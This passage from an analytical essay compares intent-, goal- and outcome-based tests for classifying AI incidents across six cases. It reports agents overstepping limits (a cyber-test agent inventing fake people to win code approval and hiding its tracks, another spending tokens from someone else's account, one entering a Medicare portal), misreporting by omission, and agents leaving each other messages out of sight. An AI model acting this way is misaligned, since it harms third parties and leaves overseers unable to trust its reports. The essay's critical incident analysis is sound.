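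The Institute had authorised the agents to attack only simulated networks. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. OpenAI points out in its account of the tests that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

Nobody asked for or wanted fake identities, so this counts as an unintended harm under the human-intent test. But the deception was a means to an end, because the agent invented people to get its code approved and wanted that approval so it could finish the exercise. The Institute's phrase "goal-directed deception" is therefore more accurate than its description of the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, which could misleadingly suggest a side effect.

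Investigators are less sure whether the agent knew it was deceiving a real person, and the Institute calls the evidence mixed. The agent covered its tracks, which shows it considered that a reader might become suspicious, but it might have done the same if it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that the Institute "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off (Willison, 2026). The Institute instead described the incident as AI agents taking unsanctioned action. Both descriptions are accurate, and the Institute accepts much of the criticism behind Willison's. It says that it was too slow to revisit its judgment about internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly,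 so that the agent believed it could succeed only by going out of bounds. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and misbehaved anyway, so the faulty set-up can't fully explain the misbehavior.

The case would leave almost nothing to record under a strict outcome test, though the AI Incident Database could list it as a near harm and the OECD could list it as a hazard.

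### Small outcomes

In the remaining cases, nobody asked for an attack. In June 2026, an AI agent working on a benign research task entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Under the human-intent test, this was not intentional harm, because the task was benign. The system-goal test depends on whether the agent entered the portal as a means of doing the research or by mistake. The outcome test depends on whether the agent saw or copied anyone's records, regardless of the purpose of the research.

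The other case involves cryptocurrency tokens with no monetary value. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an OpenAI research model that was working on a cryptocurrency trading program as part of its training. It had to deploy code on a test network, where developers use free tokens to try out their software. When it couldn't get tokens in the usual way, it searched for accounts whose keys were publicly known, found one with enough tokens and spent them. Its final report did not mention where the tokens had come from. This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it on 25 September.

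Judged by outcome, this incident is about as minor as one can be. One user's account lost some play money and a transaction fee. Few incident databases would have reason to list it, and it would score zero on a scale based on financial cost.

The incident looks much worse under the system-goal test. The agent needed something that belonged to another account, recognised that taking it might be wrong, and took it to finish its task. With real money, the same sequence would be theft. OpenAI concluded that the model relied on its own view of whether anyone would be hurt, when it needed permission from the account's owner.

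The agent had in effect applied the outcome test to its own action. It asked whether using the funds was ethical and answered that they were effectively abandoned and had no value. Anyone who classifies harm only by outcome would reach the same verdict, and so will find it hard to say what was wrong with that reasoning. It was wrong because the account wasn't the agent's to use, and because an agent that decides for itself when permission matters will sooner or later misjudge what something is worth.

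The agent might not have taken real money, since it gave the tokens' lack of value as a reason for taking them. OpenAI could test this by giving the same model the same task with simulated accounts that appear to hold real money.

The omission is ambiguous too. Tom's Guide treats it as a choice not to tell the developers, but a short summary of a long task leaves out a lot. Runs in which the agent gets its tokens honestly would be a useful comparison. If the agent usually reports the source in those runs and leaves it out only when the source is somebody else's account, it is probably concealing something.

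In September, OpenAI confirmed another case of this kind, in which its agents had filled a dormant wiki with their messages. Europe's rules set deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. As The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out, a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit any of these categories cleanly. Tyler Johnston, founder of an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events" either. OpenAI is preparing a voluntary framework for disclosing them, which Johnston thinks is too limited. Yet in May, the first visible sign of what became the attack on Hugging Face was also agents leaving each other messages where they shouldn't. A rule that required reports only after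 measurable harm would not have covered it.

Even a large outcome may escape the rules. The Next Web reports that the European duty to disclose serious incidents begins once a company puts a model on the market, and that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never for sale. (GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up the other 5% of the attackers, is publicly available, so the exemption may not be complete.)

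### The six cases side by side

In the table's human-intent column, "aimed at" refers to what the people who set the task wanted. The system-goal column shows what the agents were trying to achieve.

| Case | What people asked for | Human-intent test | System-goal test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | break-ins at about thirty organisations | aimed at | aimed at, as a means to the assigned tasks | a few organisations breached and private data taken |
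| Hugging Face | use of one weakness in a test program | not aimed at, with signs of negligence | aimed at, as a means to a passing score | dozens of servers breached and some private data taken |
| Medicare portal | benign research | not aimed at | a means if entry served the research | entry to a public health insurance portal |
| Anthropic's evaluations | an attack on a fictional company | attack aimed at, real victims not | break-ins aimed at, mostly in the belief that the targets were simulated | three organisations breached, and malicious software run on 15 systems |
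| AISI's runs | an attack on a simulated network | not aimed at | deception aimed at, as a means to finishing the exercise | no real-world harm found, one serious near miss |
| Test currency | code deployed on a test network | not aimed at | spending aimed at, as a means; reason for the omission unknown | tokens with no monetary value spent |
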